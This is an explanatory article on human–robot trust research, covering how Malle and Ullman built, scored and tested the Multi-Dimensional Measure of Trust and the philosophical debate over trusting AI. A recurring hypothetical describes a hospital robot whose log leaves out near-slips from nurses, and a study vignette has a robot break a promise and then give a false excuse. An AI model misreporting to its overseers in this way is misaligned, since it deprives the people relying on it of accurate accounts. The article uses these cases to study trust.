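# Human–Robot Trust Research at Brown's Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative and the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust

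## What do Malle and Ullman mean by trusting a robot?

Researchers who study human–robot trust ask when people are willing to depend on a robot and what they expect of it when they do. Brown University's Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative brings together faculty, students and affiliates who work on robots that meet social needs and on the ethical, legal and economic questions they raise. Its website lists the psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Michael Littman as co-directors and Daniel Ullman as a researcher. The trust research came out of Malle's psychology laboratory, where Ullman wrote a doctoral dissertation, *Developing a Multi-Dimensional Model and Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2021), with Malle as adviser. Together they built the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), a short questionnaire on which people rate how well words such as "reliable" or "sincere"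 describe a person, robot or program.

### Two research traditions

Their account combines two older lines of research. The first, on trust in automation, deals mostly with performance. According to *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), researchers in this line try to improve trust either by changing the system until it performs as users expect or by telling users how well it performs. Character hardly matters here, since people don't question the intentions of a device like a thermostat. It matters a great deal in the second line, on trust between people, because a colleague may let you down either through lack of skill or because they see an advantage in it.

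A common definition of trust in organisations, which *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) quotes, describes a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important, whether or not one can monitor them. The best-known model of what produces that willingness is the one Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995. It has three perceived attributes, which Esterwood, Bhatti and Robert (2024), in *Old Wine in New Bottles*, summarise. Ability is competence and skill, benevolence is the intention to act in the trustor's best interest, and integrity is honesty and adherence to principles. (The trustor is the one who trusts; the trustee is the person or machine on the other side.)

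Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, write that they began with one broad dimension from each tradition, which they now call performance trust and moral trust. Performance trust is the expectation that an agent is reliable and competent. Moral trust is the expectation that it is ethical and sincere and, in the later version of the questionnaire, benevolent.

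The traditions overlap somewhat. A popular checklist for trust in automation, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, includes items on whether a system is deceptive and whether it behaves in an underhanded way. But the checklist has no subdivisions, so it groups suspicion of a system's intent with doubts about its dependability, while Malle and Ullman separate the two.

### The definition, step by step

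Malle and Ullman define trust in their chapter of the 2021 book *Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, and the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* entry reproduces the definition. In their account, trust is a relation between two parties in which the trustee is going to do something that matters to the trustor and could help or cause harm. The trustor accepts this vulnerability because they expect the trustee's action to have certain characteristics. These may concern performance (ability, reliability), morality (honesty, integrity, benevolence), or both. In a 2025 talk titled *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, Malle describes the expectation a little differently, saying that the trustor expects the trustee to minimise the risk because of attributes that make the trustee trustworthy.

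The "because" in this definition is important. A patient who lets a robot lift her only because no nurse is free has accepted the risk, but not out of trust. Another patient may think the robot perfectly trustworthy and still refuse, because she has a broken hip and one failure would do too much harm. The questionnaire records the expectation, or perceived trustworthiness, not the acceptance of risk. Malle roughly equates trust with that expectation, which makes trust easier to measure but leaves out a little of the definition.

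Suppose a hospital robot that moves patients from bed to chair has never dropped anyone, but its software leaves near-slips out of the log that the nurses read. A patient who knows only about the lifts has some grounds for performance trust, and may well extend moral trust too because she has no reason not to. Then a nurse compares the log with camera footage and finds the omissions. The patient can still expect a safe lift tomorrow, but she can no longer expect to hear about it if something goes wrong, and that expectation belongs to moral trust. Her performance trust may also fall, since the clean log was part of the evidence that the robot was reliable. Before the nurse checked, the patient could have wrongly rated the robot's honesty as high, and a questionnaire about how an agent seems could not have revealed the error.

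Researchers don't always need a long list of words to study trust in a robot. Malle and Ullman accept that "Do you feel you can trust X?" may suffice for a researcher who only wants a general feeling. Where that is too vague, "Do you trust X to do Y?" may be enough if the researcher can say exactly what Y is, as in "Do you trust this robot to lift you into the chair?"

Trust is harder to measure when nobody can specify beforehand what the robot is being trusted to do. A robot that spends a year on a ward will lift people, report incidents, answer questions and overhear things, and a patient has expectations about all of it. The researcher then has to ask about the attributes the patient uses to predict the robot's conduct, and there is probably more than one. Malle and Ullman note that we may trust one person with a risky task because they are competent, another to tell us the truth because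 they are candid, and a third to benefit us even if that means bending the rules slightly. In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, a review of trust questionnaires for automation, Razin and Feigh (2023) also say that one or two questions can be appropriate in some contexts, though such short scales reveal little about what trust consists of.

### Expectations that outrun the machine

*Trust and the Discrepancy between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots* (Malle, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) argues that social robots lead people to expect too much of them. Among people, a social cue usually reflects a real capacity. Someone who follows your gaze, for example, is attending to what you attend to. An engineer can make a robot follow your gaze with a simple algorithm and no understanding, but people will still assume the robot understands. They also assume the robot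 has other skills that a human would have. A robot that can tutor a child seems likely to notice the child choking on a toy, because any human tutor would, but it may not be able to.

Malle and colleagues compare the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, with SoftBank's Pepper. The Roomba changed in small steps. Spoken messages replaced coded beeps, and rudimentary maps replaced random driving, so owners only had to revise their understanding of the machine slightly, and they could check it by using the machine. Pepper came with a head, eyes, gesturing arms and marketing about an "emotional engine", although Malle and colleagues say it had no programmed emotional model when they were writing.

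Moral trust seems especially easy to misplace. In earlier research they cite, features such as eyelashes, skin and clothing led people to infer feelings and moral capacities, including the capacity to tell right from wrong, while arms and torsos suggested the ability to perceive and act. If so, a designer can raise moral expectations without changing the robot's behavior. Malle and colleagues also suggest that beliefs about a robot's benevolence may change more slowly than beliefs about its competence, in which case a mistaken moral expectation would last longer.

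Malle and Ullman aim for what they call justified trust, in which people expect a robot to be just as reliable, capable and ethical as it really is. They recommend designing robots in small steps and adding each humanlike feature only once the ability behind it works. They doubt that information alone can keep expectations accurate, because people do not read manuals, and in one study participants took the visual perspective of a very humanlike robot even after hearing that it was a wax figure. Small steps can fail too. Even if a car takes over the driving gradually, the driver will at some point become a passenger and take a nap.

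One of Malle and Ullman's examples, a robot that says "Hi, how are you?" but cannot answer the same question, is less of a worry now that language models can hold conversations. But they also foresaw a later difficulty. When a machine explains itself well, people may infer that it is self-aware or cares about their needs.

### Can anyone trust a machine at all?

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on artificial intelligence but cannot properly trust it. Ryan sets five conditions for A to trust B to do X: A is confident that B will do X, A thinks B is competent, A is vulnerable to B's actions, B could betray A, and A thinks B acts from the right sort of motive. Philosophers disagree about that motive. Affective accounts of trust require goodwill towards A, while normative accounts require a commitment to A for which others can hold B responsible. Ryan thinks AI meets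 the first three conditions but fails the last two, because it feels nothing and cannot be held responsible for what it does. A third group of accounts, which Ryan calls rational, drops the last two conditions and treats trust as a prediction, but Ryan argues that this is only reliance.

Much of Ryan's argument depends on the difference between betrayal and disappointment. An elevator that breaks down or a dog that tears up the couch disappoints us, but a friend who tells our secret betrays us. Ryan borrows another example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They may find him reliable, but they have no reason to find him trustworthy. Ryan limits the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. This restriction matters more now that one model can converse, write code and operate other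 software, though the points about feeling and responsibility do not obviously depend on how many tasks a system can do.

By this standard, performance trust is just reliance. Moral trust is harder to dismiss because it is an expectation of honesty and goodwill. A patient who believes that the lifting robot cares about her has the attitude Ryan's fifth condition describes, since that condition concerns what the trustor thinks. Ryan would call her trust misplaced, and holds that all trust in AI is. But misplaced trust does occur (Ryan quotes Onora O'Neill on deceivers who attract it), and psychologists can measure it.

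Malle thinks the critical question is whether people treat language models as agents that can be trustworthy, rather than whether it makes sense to do so. He proposes studying the conditions under which people do, such as the machine's style of communication or who owns it. Some people decline to rate robots on moral words at all.

This seems a sufficient defence of the questionnaire, but it leaves open whether people who ascribe honesty to a robot are right. That question must matter to Malle, given the 2020 chapter's concern with unjustified trust. It also leaves open what the ratings are about. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* says that talk of trusting AI is a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. Somebody wrote the software that drops near-slips from the hospital log, so a patient who gives the robot a low rating for sincerity may be judging the manufacturer. We can't tell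 from the rating alone which she meant. Ryan raises a related practical worry that calling the machine trustworthy or untrustworthy can divert responsibility from the people who made it.

On Simion and Kelp's account, which *Beyond the algorithm* discusses, goodwill can strengthen trustworthiness but is not essential to it. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. An artificial agent's obligations derive from its functions, both those its designers intended and those that emerge from a history of successful performance. If recording incidents is part of the lifting robot's function, an incomplete log would make the robot less trustworthy in the full sense, even if it has no feelings. Working from robot research, Hannibal (2022) argues in *Exploring the Situated Vulnerabilities of Robots* that reliance is no longer an adequate concept once people perceive robots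 as social. This is plausible as a claim about human psychology, but it does not show that the robots deserve what people feel towards them.

### Does research on robots need its own measure?

Esterwood and colleagues sorted the items of three popular trust measures (Mayer's for people, Jian's checklist for automation and the MDMT for robots) under Mayer's categories of ability, benevolence and integrity. "Skilled" and "reliable" went under ability, "kind" and "considerate" under benevolence, and "candid" and "principled" under integrity. If the items are this similar, the three questionnaires may be measuring the same thing in different words. Esterwood and colleagues know of no robust study that compares how well such measures work across different kinds of agent, and they conclude that there is so far no compelling reason to prefer any one of them for robots.

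Many robot studies have borrowed questionnaires designed for people. If robots need separate ones, some of those results are in doubt. Otherwise, researchers can pool the results with confidence. Razin and Feigh complain that so many researchers have created their own instruments that findings have become difficult to compare. Esterwood and colleagues also give the case for separate measures. A question about the benevolence of a plainly mechanical device might confuse people, and confused answers would poorly predict their behavior.

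Malle and Ullman had four complaints about the measures available when they began in 2017: some took too long, some were adapted from research on people or automation, some lacked a theory, and some had statistical weaknesses. Only the second complaint depends on robots being special. They also didn't intend the MDMT only for robots. In *MDMT*, their instructions for the first version, Ullman and Malle (2019) offer it for trust between people as well, and they later add AI and animals. Esterwood and colleagues would also find a measure that works across agents useful, so the open question is whether Mayer's measure would have been good enough.

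The sorting exercise is weaker evidence on that question than it looks, because it rests on the three researchers' reading of the wording and involved no respondents. The fit is also poor in one place, where the MDMT's word "consistent" sits under ability but Mayer's item about whether an agent's actions and behaviours are consistent sits under integrity. A reasonable explanation is that erratic conduct suggests weak principles in a person but a faulty sensor in a robot. Mayer's model also has no separate dimension for reliability, as Malle and Ullman's does. This may be part of why they hold, as Esterwood and colleagues report, that their dimensions are not fully compatible with Mayer's model.

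That is an argument for a different set of dimensions, but it doesn't show that the new questionnaire works better. To test that, someone would have to give both questionnaires to the same people about the same robots and see which scores better predict who agrees to be lifted.

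## How was the questionnaire built, and how is it scored?

In three online studies, Malle and Ullman asked laypeople which words for trustworthiness belong together. They turned each group of words into a subscale, a set of items whose average gives the score for one dimension of trust. Other researchers who write trust questionnaires for robots often consult specialists. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (Korpan, 2024) describes two such scales, of 37 and 40 items, whose developers each asked 11 experts to judge the draft.

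### Rating 62 words

For their first study, published in 2018, Malle and Ullman took 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled" and "honest", from the research literature and a thesaurus. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, placed each one on a scale between two kinds of trust. Malle and Ullman defined capacity trust as "trusting that an agent is capable of completing a task" and personal trust as "trusting that an agent will not place you at risk". They expected two groups of words, one for each kind, but four groups described the ratings better. They named these Capable, Reliable, Ethical and Sincere.

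A scale with two ends can produce four groups because the analysis is based on how ratings vary from person to person, not on each word's average position. Suppose people disagree about "diligent", and those who place it nearer the capacity end also place "rigorous" nearer that end. The two words then vary together, even if a third word with the same average position does not vary with them.

Principal components analysis finds such patterns across all the words at once, starting from the covariance of every pair of words. The first component is the weighted sum of ratings that varies most between participants. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. For two words whose ratings each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of *r*, the components have variances of 1 + *r* and 1 − *r*. At *r* = 0.8, the first component has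 1.8 of the total variance of 2, or 90%, so one number can nearly replace two. At *r* = 0, combining them gains nothing.

*Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* reports a 2019 experiment in which Ullman and Malle analysed how ratings of robots on 16 items changed after participants received new information. Researchers commonly keep only components with a variance above 1, because any other component holds no more information than a single item. Two components passed this threshold. Ullman and Malle then rotated them, redrawing the axes so that each item belonged as clearly as possible to one component. All eight Reliable and Capable items fell on the first, which accounted for 35.2% of the variance, and all eight Ethical and Sincere items fell on the second, which accounted for 29.4%. People may therefore distinguish more kinds of trustworthiness when they think about words than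 when they judge a particular robot.

Choosing how many components to keep is partly a matter of judgment. Reviewers at the HRI Scale Database found no description of how Malle and Ullman chose the number for the first version, or of how they removed items. According to Korpan, the 2018 analysis left 20 words. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (2021), Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues tested a 20-word list from this stage. The list includes "honest", "truthful" and "benevolent", which are not in MDMT v1.

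### Sorting words into labelled bins

In the second study, participants sorted 32 trust words, many of them from the first study, and five unrelated filler words into five bins. Four bins represented types of person, each described by a single trait (reliable, capable, sincere or ethical), and the fifth was for other words. Malle and Ullman report agreement of 51% to 88% for the top words in each bin.

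Random sorting into five bins would give about 20%, so people clearly recognised the groups. But they already knew from the labels what the groups were. The study could therefore show that words fitted the four bins, but hardly that a bin was missing. A participant who thought kindness needed its own bin would have had to choose between "ethical" and "other".

According to Korpan, the researchers built the questionnaire by taking the top three words in each bin from the sorting and adding a fourth that seemed on its face to belong. They released the resulting 16 items as MDMT v1 in April 2019.

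### Sorting without labels

Malle and Ullman's reading of the literature had suggested a fifth dimension, benevolence, at least for trust between people. For his dissertation, Ullman therefore ran a study with 41 terms, deliberately including some like "kind", "looks out for others" and "shows goodwill". The 92 participants could sort the terms into two to six unlabeled bins, which they named at the end. About 74% used four or more, although using fewer would have been less work.

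The most common label was "moral", which 30 people used, followed by "competent" (29), "honest" (28), "dependable" (23) and "caring" (21). These correspond to the four earlier dimensions plus benevolence. Malle and Ullman match the next ten labels to the same five dimensions, though this takes some interpretation, since they count "loyal" as Ethical and "responsible" as Reliable. Only a third of participants used even the most common label, because people spread their choices over many similar words.

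The sorting is probably better evidence than the labels. For each of the 820 possible pairs of the 41 terms, Ullman could count how many people had put both terms in the same bin. If 69 of the 92 participants had put "kind" with "considerate" (an invented figure), the pair's co-occurrence would be 69/92, or 0.75. Terms that often share a bin are close in meaning for the people who sorted them.

One method that Ullman applied to these counts was *k*-means clustering, which divides the terms into as many groups as the analyst specifies. It assigns each term to the group with the nearest centre, recalculates the centres, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Getting five clusters this way doesn't prove that there are five dimensions, because the analyst asked for five. Malle and Ullman report that principal components analysis, network analysis and multidimensional scaling, which draws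 a map with similar terms close together, also supported five. This agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on using *k*-means, but all of these analyses used the same 92 people's sorting.

The result also depends on which words people were given to sort. Benevolence could form a group in the third study because Ullman had supplied enough words for it. Its cluster has seven words in Malle's 2025 slides, including "caring" and "considerate", whereas the 20-word list from 2018 had little besides "benevolent". Other attributes may be missing because too few words were supplied for them. Korpan describes interviews about robot assistants in which older adults raised privacy, control and companionship. Neither version of the MDMT has a word for whether a robot repeats what it overhears, though a patient may well care about this in a ward robot.

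Korpan proposes that the people a robot is meant to serve choose the attributes and revise the questions after meeting the robot. He also objects to the MDMT's samples, noting that 76.5% of participants in a validation study for the second version described themselves as non-Hispanic white. His position paper has no data on whether a questionnaire built this way would have different dimensions. The objection about missing words still seems sound, since no statistical method can recover an attribute that nobody put on the list.

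### What changed between the versions

MDMT v2, dated May 2020, has 20 items in five subscales. Malle and Ullman's 2023 article does not list the v2 items, but *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (Ren and Belpaeme, 2024) lists all 20. The v1 items below come from Ullman and Malle's instruction sheet.

| Broad factor | MDMT v1 (2019) | MDMT v2 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
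| Capacity trust (v1), performance trust (v2) | Reliable: reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent | Reliable: reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Capacity trust (v1), performance trust (v2) | Capable: capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | Competent: competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral trust | Ethical: ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | Ethical: ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
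| Moral trust | Sincere: sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | Transparent: transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral trust | No equivalent | Benevolent: benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

The Capable subscale was renamed Competent but kept its four items, so researchers can compare its scores across versions. Three other subscales each had one item replaced. "Dependable" replaced "someone you can count on", which avoids calling a robot "someone". "Moral" replaced "respectable", and "transparent" replaced "authentic" in the subscale now called Transparent. With the four Benevolent items, the revised questionnaire has seven new items and 13 old ones.

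The new name Transparent could be confusing. In Ullman's study, people grouped "transparent" with words like "honest" and "frank", but engineers also call a system transparent when others can inspect how it works. Suppose the hospital's lifting robot leaves near-slips out of its log, but its manufacturer publishes the software. A nurse might rate the robot high on "transparent" and low on "sincere", and the average would hide the difference. "Honest", the most common label people gave to this group, is not an item in either version.

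The second version is harder to evaluate from published sources. *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* (2024), the HRI Scale Database's review, credits it with 3 of the 13 items on a checklist for scale development, against 8 for v1. But the reviewers were rating the short 2023 article, and they note that much of the information is in Ullman's dissertation, so the low score reflects the article's reporting more than the questionnaire itself.

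### Giving the questionnaire

Respondents rate how well each word describes the agent on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very"). Ullman and Malle recommend presenting the v1 items in blocks of four, one from each subscale. A block might contain "reliable", "skilled", "principled" and "candid". This keeps similar words apart, so respondents are less likely to give every item in a subscale the same rating.

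The scale has eight points, from 0 to 7, although Korpan calls it a seven-point scale and some researchers have reduced it to seven points. *Making an agent's trust stable in a series of success and failure* (2023) removed the zero so that the ratings would match another questionnaire in the same experiment. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues used seven levels of agreement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". These changes make raw scores hard to compare, since a rating of 4 is the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 but slightly above the midpoint of one from 0 to 7.

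Each item also has the option "Does Not Fit", for respondents who think the word doesn't apply to the agent. A patient who rates the lifting robot 0 on "sincere" judges it insincere, while one who chooses "Does Not Fit" declines to judge its sincerity. Without the option, people who think the word doesn't apply would still have to choose a number. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues found that words many people considered inapplicable to a robot also received more "neither disagree nor agree" ratings, perhaps because some respondents used the middle of the scale to say that they could not answer. The original MDMT scale has no middle point, which makes "Does Not Fit" more important.

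A "Does Not Fit" answer still leaves the reason unclear. The respondent may think that no robot can be sincere, or only that this one can't because it doesn't speak. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues offered separate answers for these two cases and recommend adding a third for people who have too little information. A patient on her first day might need that third option because she can't yet tell whether the robot is candid.

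Researchers do not have to use every subscale. Malle and Ullman suggest that the performance subscales may be enough for automation such as self-driving cars, while a social robot that uses language may require the moral ones. The experiment that removed the zero used only the eight Reliable and Competent items, because its researchers wanted to measure trust based on those two qualities. Leaving out the moral items saves time, but researchers then cannot find out whether people had moral expectations of the machine. Keeping the items and offering "Does Not Fit" lets respondents decide whether they apply.

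The questionnaire's length matters most when researchers measure trust repeatedly to see how it changes. The full v2 takes a few minutes, and people who see the same 20 words repeatedly may start answering without thinking. Malle and Ullman have used a 10-item short form, with two items per subscale, and report that it still has good statistical properties. Missing answers affect the short form more, though, because one "Does Not Fit" response leaves only one item to measure that dimension.

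### Working out a score

A subscale score is the average of the subscale's four ratings. Ullman and Malle treat "Does Not Fit" as a missing value, so the average covers only the remaining ratings. The invented ratings below show how one patient might answer v1 after a week with the lifting robot.

| Subscale | Invented ratings | Subscale mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 6, 6, 5, 6 | 23/4 = 5.75 |
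| Capable | 5, 5, 6, 4 | 20/4 = 5.0 |
| Ethical | 4, 3, Does Not Fit, Does Not Fit | 7/2 = 3.5 |
| Sincere | 2, 3, 4, Does Not Fit | 9/3 = 3.0 |

The researcher averages the eight Reliable and Capable ratings to get a capacity trust score of 43/8 = 5.375. Only five of the eight moral trust items have ratings, so the moral trust score is 16/5 = 3.2. The patient thinks the robot is good at lifting but has doubts about its character. Both scores measure her impression of the robot, so they would be the same even if its log were more accurate than she thinks.

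A researcher who instead averaged the two moral subscale means would get (3.5 + 3.0)/2 = 3.25. The results differ because averaging the items gives more weight to Sincere, which has three answers, than to Ethical, which has two. The difference is trivial here but can be large. If another patient gave a single Ethical rating of 7 and four Sincere ratings of 1, averaging the items would give 11/5 = 2.2, while averaging the subscale means would give (7 + 1)/2 = 4.0. Ullman and Malle instruct researchers to average the items, and those who use another method should report it.

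Counting "Does Not Fit" as zero would be a worse mistake. It would lower the first patient's moral trust from 3.2 to 16/8 = 2.0, because the three words she declined to judge would be treated as ratings of zero.

Chita-Tegmark and colleagues recommend that researchers account for inapplicable answers when reporting and interpreting results. A score of 3.2 from five answers is weaker evidence than the same score from eight, and readers can't tell the two apart from the average alone. Ullman and Malle's instructions set no minimum number of answers, so a single rating can produce a subscale score. A patient who chooses "Does Not Fit" for all four words has no score on that subscale and isn't counted in the group's average for it.

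This can mislead researchers who compare robots. Suppose 100 people rate a robot vacuum cleaner and another 100 rate a talking humanoid. Only 30 rate the vacuum cleaner's sincerity, with an average of 5.0, while 95 rate the humanoid's, with an average of 4.5. The vacuum cleaner appears more sincere, but its average comes only from the minority who think a vacuum cleaner can be sincere. Readers could see this difference if researchers reported the counts beside the averages.

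## How well does the questionnaire hold up under testing?

Researchers can average any four ratings, so they need to test whether an MDMT subscale score means anything. They have to check whether the ratings within a subscale agree, whether the subscales measure different things, and whether words like "principled" apply to robots at all. All three checks concern people's impressions of a robot, not how trustworthy it really is.

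### Do the items of a subscale agree?

If four items measure the same impression, people who give a robot a high rating on one should tend to give it high ratings on the others. Cronbach's alpha is a number that expresses how far this is so. In its simplest form, for *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, the formula is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Four items with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 2/2.5, or .80. Alpha is 0 when items are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. Researchers usually want at least .70.

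For v1, Ullman and Malle report alphas of .92 for Reliable, .92 for Capable, .81 for Ethical and .79 for Sincere. These alphas imply that the items correlate at about .74 on average in the two performance subscales and less strongly, at about .50, in the two moral ones. In *A Touching Connection*, Law, Malle and Scheutz report alphas from .72 to .88 for an earlier form of the questionnaire. Malle and Ullman later gave a range from the .70s to the .90s for both versions. The items within each subscale correlate well enough to average.

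Cronbach's alpha can't show how many things a set of items measures. Suppose eight items form two clusters of four, with correlations of .7 within each cluster and .3 between clusters. The average correlation is .47, yet alpha for all eight items is still .88. Malle and Ullman report good alphas for both the broad factors and the subscales, which is compatible with either two dimensions or five.

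### The 2019 experiment

If reliability and capability are separate dimensions, information about a robot's reliability should change its Reliable score more than its Capable score. Ullman and Malle tested this in 2019 with vignettes, short written scenarios that people judge in place of a real robot. They recruited 798 adults on Mechanical Turk, paid each 40 cents for a four-minute study, and analysed 759 responses after removing low-quality ones.

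Each participant read about one robot, which worked in an airport, a bar, a nuclear reactor facility or an airplane, and rated it on all 16 items. The participant then read that the robot's behavior had become better or worse on one of the four dimensions, and rated it again. The four scenarios, four dimensions and two directions of change made 32 versions, with about 25 people in each.

In the airport version, the robot is a security officer that picks suspicious travelers for full-body pat-downs. The table shows what participants read about it. The last column gives the range across the four subscales of η², the share of the variation in scores that an experimental change accounts for.

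| Dimension | Robot at first | Change for the better | Change for the worse | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Completes the task 7 times out of 10 | 10 times out of 10 | 4 times out of 10 | .06 to .24 |
| Capable | Selects travelers | Does so by itself | Does so only when a supervisor prompts it | 0 to .03 |
| Ethical | Follows most airport procedures | Follows all of them | Disregards them | .13 to .23 |
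| Sincere | Selects travelers | Gives the reason | Does not give the real reason | 0 to .03 |

Whether the news was good or bad strongly affected scores on every subscale, accounting for 43% of the variation in how much Reliable scores changed, 39% for Capable, and 17% for each of the moral subscales. But Reliable and Capable scores moved together whichever dimension the news was about, and so did Ethical and Sincere scores.

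Part of the trouble was that the news about capability and sincerity had almost no effect. This isn't very surprising for capability, since a robot that waits for a supervisor's prompt may be just as skilled as one that doesn't. The sincerity result is more surprising, because hiding the real reason for a pat-down seems clearly insincere. Perhaps people don't expect security officers to explain themselves. The experiment could not fairly test the Capable and Sincere subscales, because participants never received strong evidence about either quality.

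The principal components analysis of these changes in ratings has the same weakness. It found one performance component and one moral component, but only two of the four kinds of news changed ratings much, one about performance and one about morality. The analysis was therefore likely to find two components even if people can distinguish four dimensions. Ullman and Malle claim only "partial support" for a multidimensional concept of trust, and they note that even the two broad dimensions behaved rather alike.

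### The dissertation's final study

Ullman returned to the problem in the last study of his dissertation, this time with five subscales and with human agents as well as robots. Malle and Ullman report that scores on all five subscales changed differently depending on what people learned. For example, news about an agent's kindness changed the Benevolent score more than it changed the other scores, and more than news about reliability or sincerity did.

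Both comparisons are necessary. Suppose news of kindness raises a robot's Benevolent score by 2 points and its Reliable score by 0.5. This could happen just because Benevolent scores are easier to move. Now suppose news of reliability raises the Benevolent score by 0.5 and the Reliable score by 2. Neither an easily moved subscale nor an especially striking piece of news can explain both results, so people must be distinguishing kindness from reliability to some extent. (These numbers are invented.)

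This is the best evidence for five dimensions in people's ratings, rather than in how they sort words. Malle and Ullman's summary has no effect sizes, however, and gives details only for benevolence, which was probably the easiest of the five to separate from reliability. Separating Reliable from Competent, or Ethical from Transparent, would be a harder and more useful test, since those pairs moved together in 2019 under their earlier names.

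### Five groups of words, two groups of ratings

People sort trust words into about five groups, but their ratings of a particular robot or person usually form only two. Malle and Ullman acknowledge that the subscales often correlate above .50 and that principal components analysis typically yields only the performance and moral factors.

One of their two explanations is that people can draw more distinctions than they do. A patient knows that "kind" and "candid" mean different things, but after a week with the lifting robot she may only have a general sense of whether it has a good character. If so, her four-item averages for Benevolent and Transparent both measure that general impression, and a researcher loses little by combining them.

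The other explanation is that people do sometimes make the finer distinctions, but the usual analysis hides them. Height and weight are highly correlated, for example, but a diet changes only weight. Likewise, a robot that lifts patients skilfully but turns up for only half its appointments should get a high Competent score and a low Reliable one. Such robots may be too rare in experiments to affect the correlations much.

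Malle and Ullman note that principal components analysis is designed to clump correlated items together. A calculation shows that, under the common rule of counting only components with a variance above 1, the analysis can merge two subscales that still differ quite a lot. If two subscales each have four items and an alpha of .92, and all items within a subscale correlate equally at *w* and all pairs across subscales at *b*, the component that separates the subscales has a variance of 1 + 3*w* − 4*b*. Here *w* is about .74, so the variance falls below 1 once *b* exceeds about .56. At that point the two subscale scores correlate at about .69, which means they share slightly less than half their variance.

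This makes the second explanation possible but doesn't prove it. Malle and Ullman suggest testing predictive validity, which is whether a score predicts what it should. On the hospital ward, a researcher could check whether, after accounting for Ethical and Benevolent scores, patients' Transparent scores predict how often they ask a nurse to confirm what the robot told them. If the Transparent score adds nothing to the prediction in many such tests, there is little reason to report it separately.

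It is hard to test whether the questionnaire predicts behavior because, as Malle and Ullman say, research on robots has few well-understood standard criteria against which to check a new measure. They say researchers will have to develop the criteria and the measure together. That seems right, but it means that when a subscale fails to predict a behavior, a defender of the five subscales can always say the behavior was a poor criterion. It would help if researchers stated in advance what each subscale should predict.

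Recent work on other questionnaires suggests that the number of separable dimensions depends on the items and the kind of agent. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) tests a scale for trust in AI with confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify beforehand which items belong together and check how well the data fit. The fit was acceptable to good for four factors. Two of them, competence and a combination of benevolence and integrity, resemble performance and moral trust. They correlated at about .63, which is high but consistent with two dimensions. Benevolence and integrity shared a single factor, whereas MDMT v2 has separate Benevolent and Ethical subscales.

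*Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a two-factor model of six questions also fit well, but the factors correlated at .94. The paper still treats them as different facets of trust. Because a person's position on one factor nearly determines their position on the other, good fit alone is a weak reason to report two scores.

Neither of these analyses used the MDMT's items, and independent factor analyses of the MDMT itself are hard to find. For now, researchers have good reason to report performance trust and moral trust separately. Reporting the five subscale scores is riskier, unless the researcher states beforehand which subscales they expect to diverge.

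### Do the words apply to robots at all?

A moral subscale could have a high alpha and still measure something other than what was intended, if many respondents think that no robot can be honest or dishonest. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues investigated this with the 20-word list from 2018 and two other trust questionnaires. In their first study, 78 people watched a short video that used text and a picture of a robot to tell a story set in an office building. The robot leads the viewer to a meeting room, but first enters the wrong room and spins around twice. Later, a fire alarm sounds, and the robot beckons the viewer away from a glowing exit sign.

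Each participant then rated the robot on one set of items, and could answer that an item did not apply to this robot or to robots in general. The 21 people given the moral words said that, on average, 34.3% of them did not apply to robots in general. The figure was 6.7% for the 21 people given the performance words, and zero for the other two questionnaires. In the moral-word group, nine people rejected "truthful" for all robots, and nine rejected "benevolent". Answers in that group varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32.6 percentage points, so some people must have rejected most of the list while others rejected little or none.

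The explanations people gave are more troubling than the percentages. Some participants gave high ratings, reasoning that robots cannot lie or have bad intentions. One could not see how the robot could be "disingenuous". Others said that robots have no feelings and rated them low for that reason. Both groups were denying that the robot has a mind like ours, but they gave opposite ratings. A third group rated the programming or the programmer. If people read moral words this differently, that might partly explain why the moral subscales have lower alphas.

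The second study had 126 participants. About half read the evacuation story again, and the rest read about a humanoid robot that plays a computer game against you. The humanoid promises not to freeze your spaceship, freezes it anyway, and then apologises, saying it pushed the wrong button. The table shows the average share of items that people rejected when they had the option.

| Items and answer | Evacuation robot | Humanoid game robot |
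|---|---|---|
| Moral words, not applicable to robots in general | 19.4% | 4.0% |
| Moral words, not applicable to this robot | 12.5% | 1.7% |
| Performance words, not applicable to robots in general | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| Performance words, not applicable to this robot | 6.3% | 3.7% |

The robot in the story greatly affected whether people thought the moral words applied to robots in general, though logically it should have made no difference. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues conclude that people's ideas about robots are fragile. They advise against deleting moral items, because a word that seems absurd for one robot may seem natural for another. But the two stories differed in several ways. The humanoid had a human shape, spoke, made a promise and broke it, so we can't tell which of these made the moral words seem to fit.

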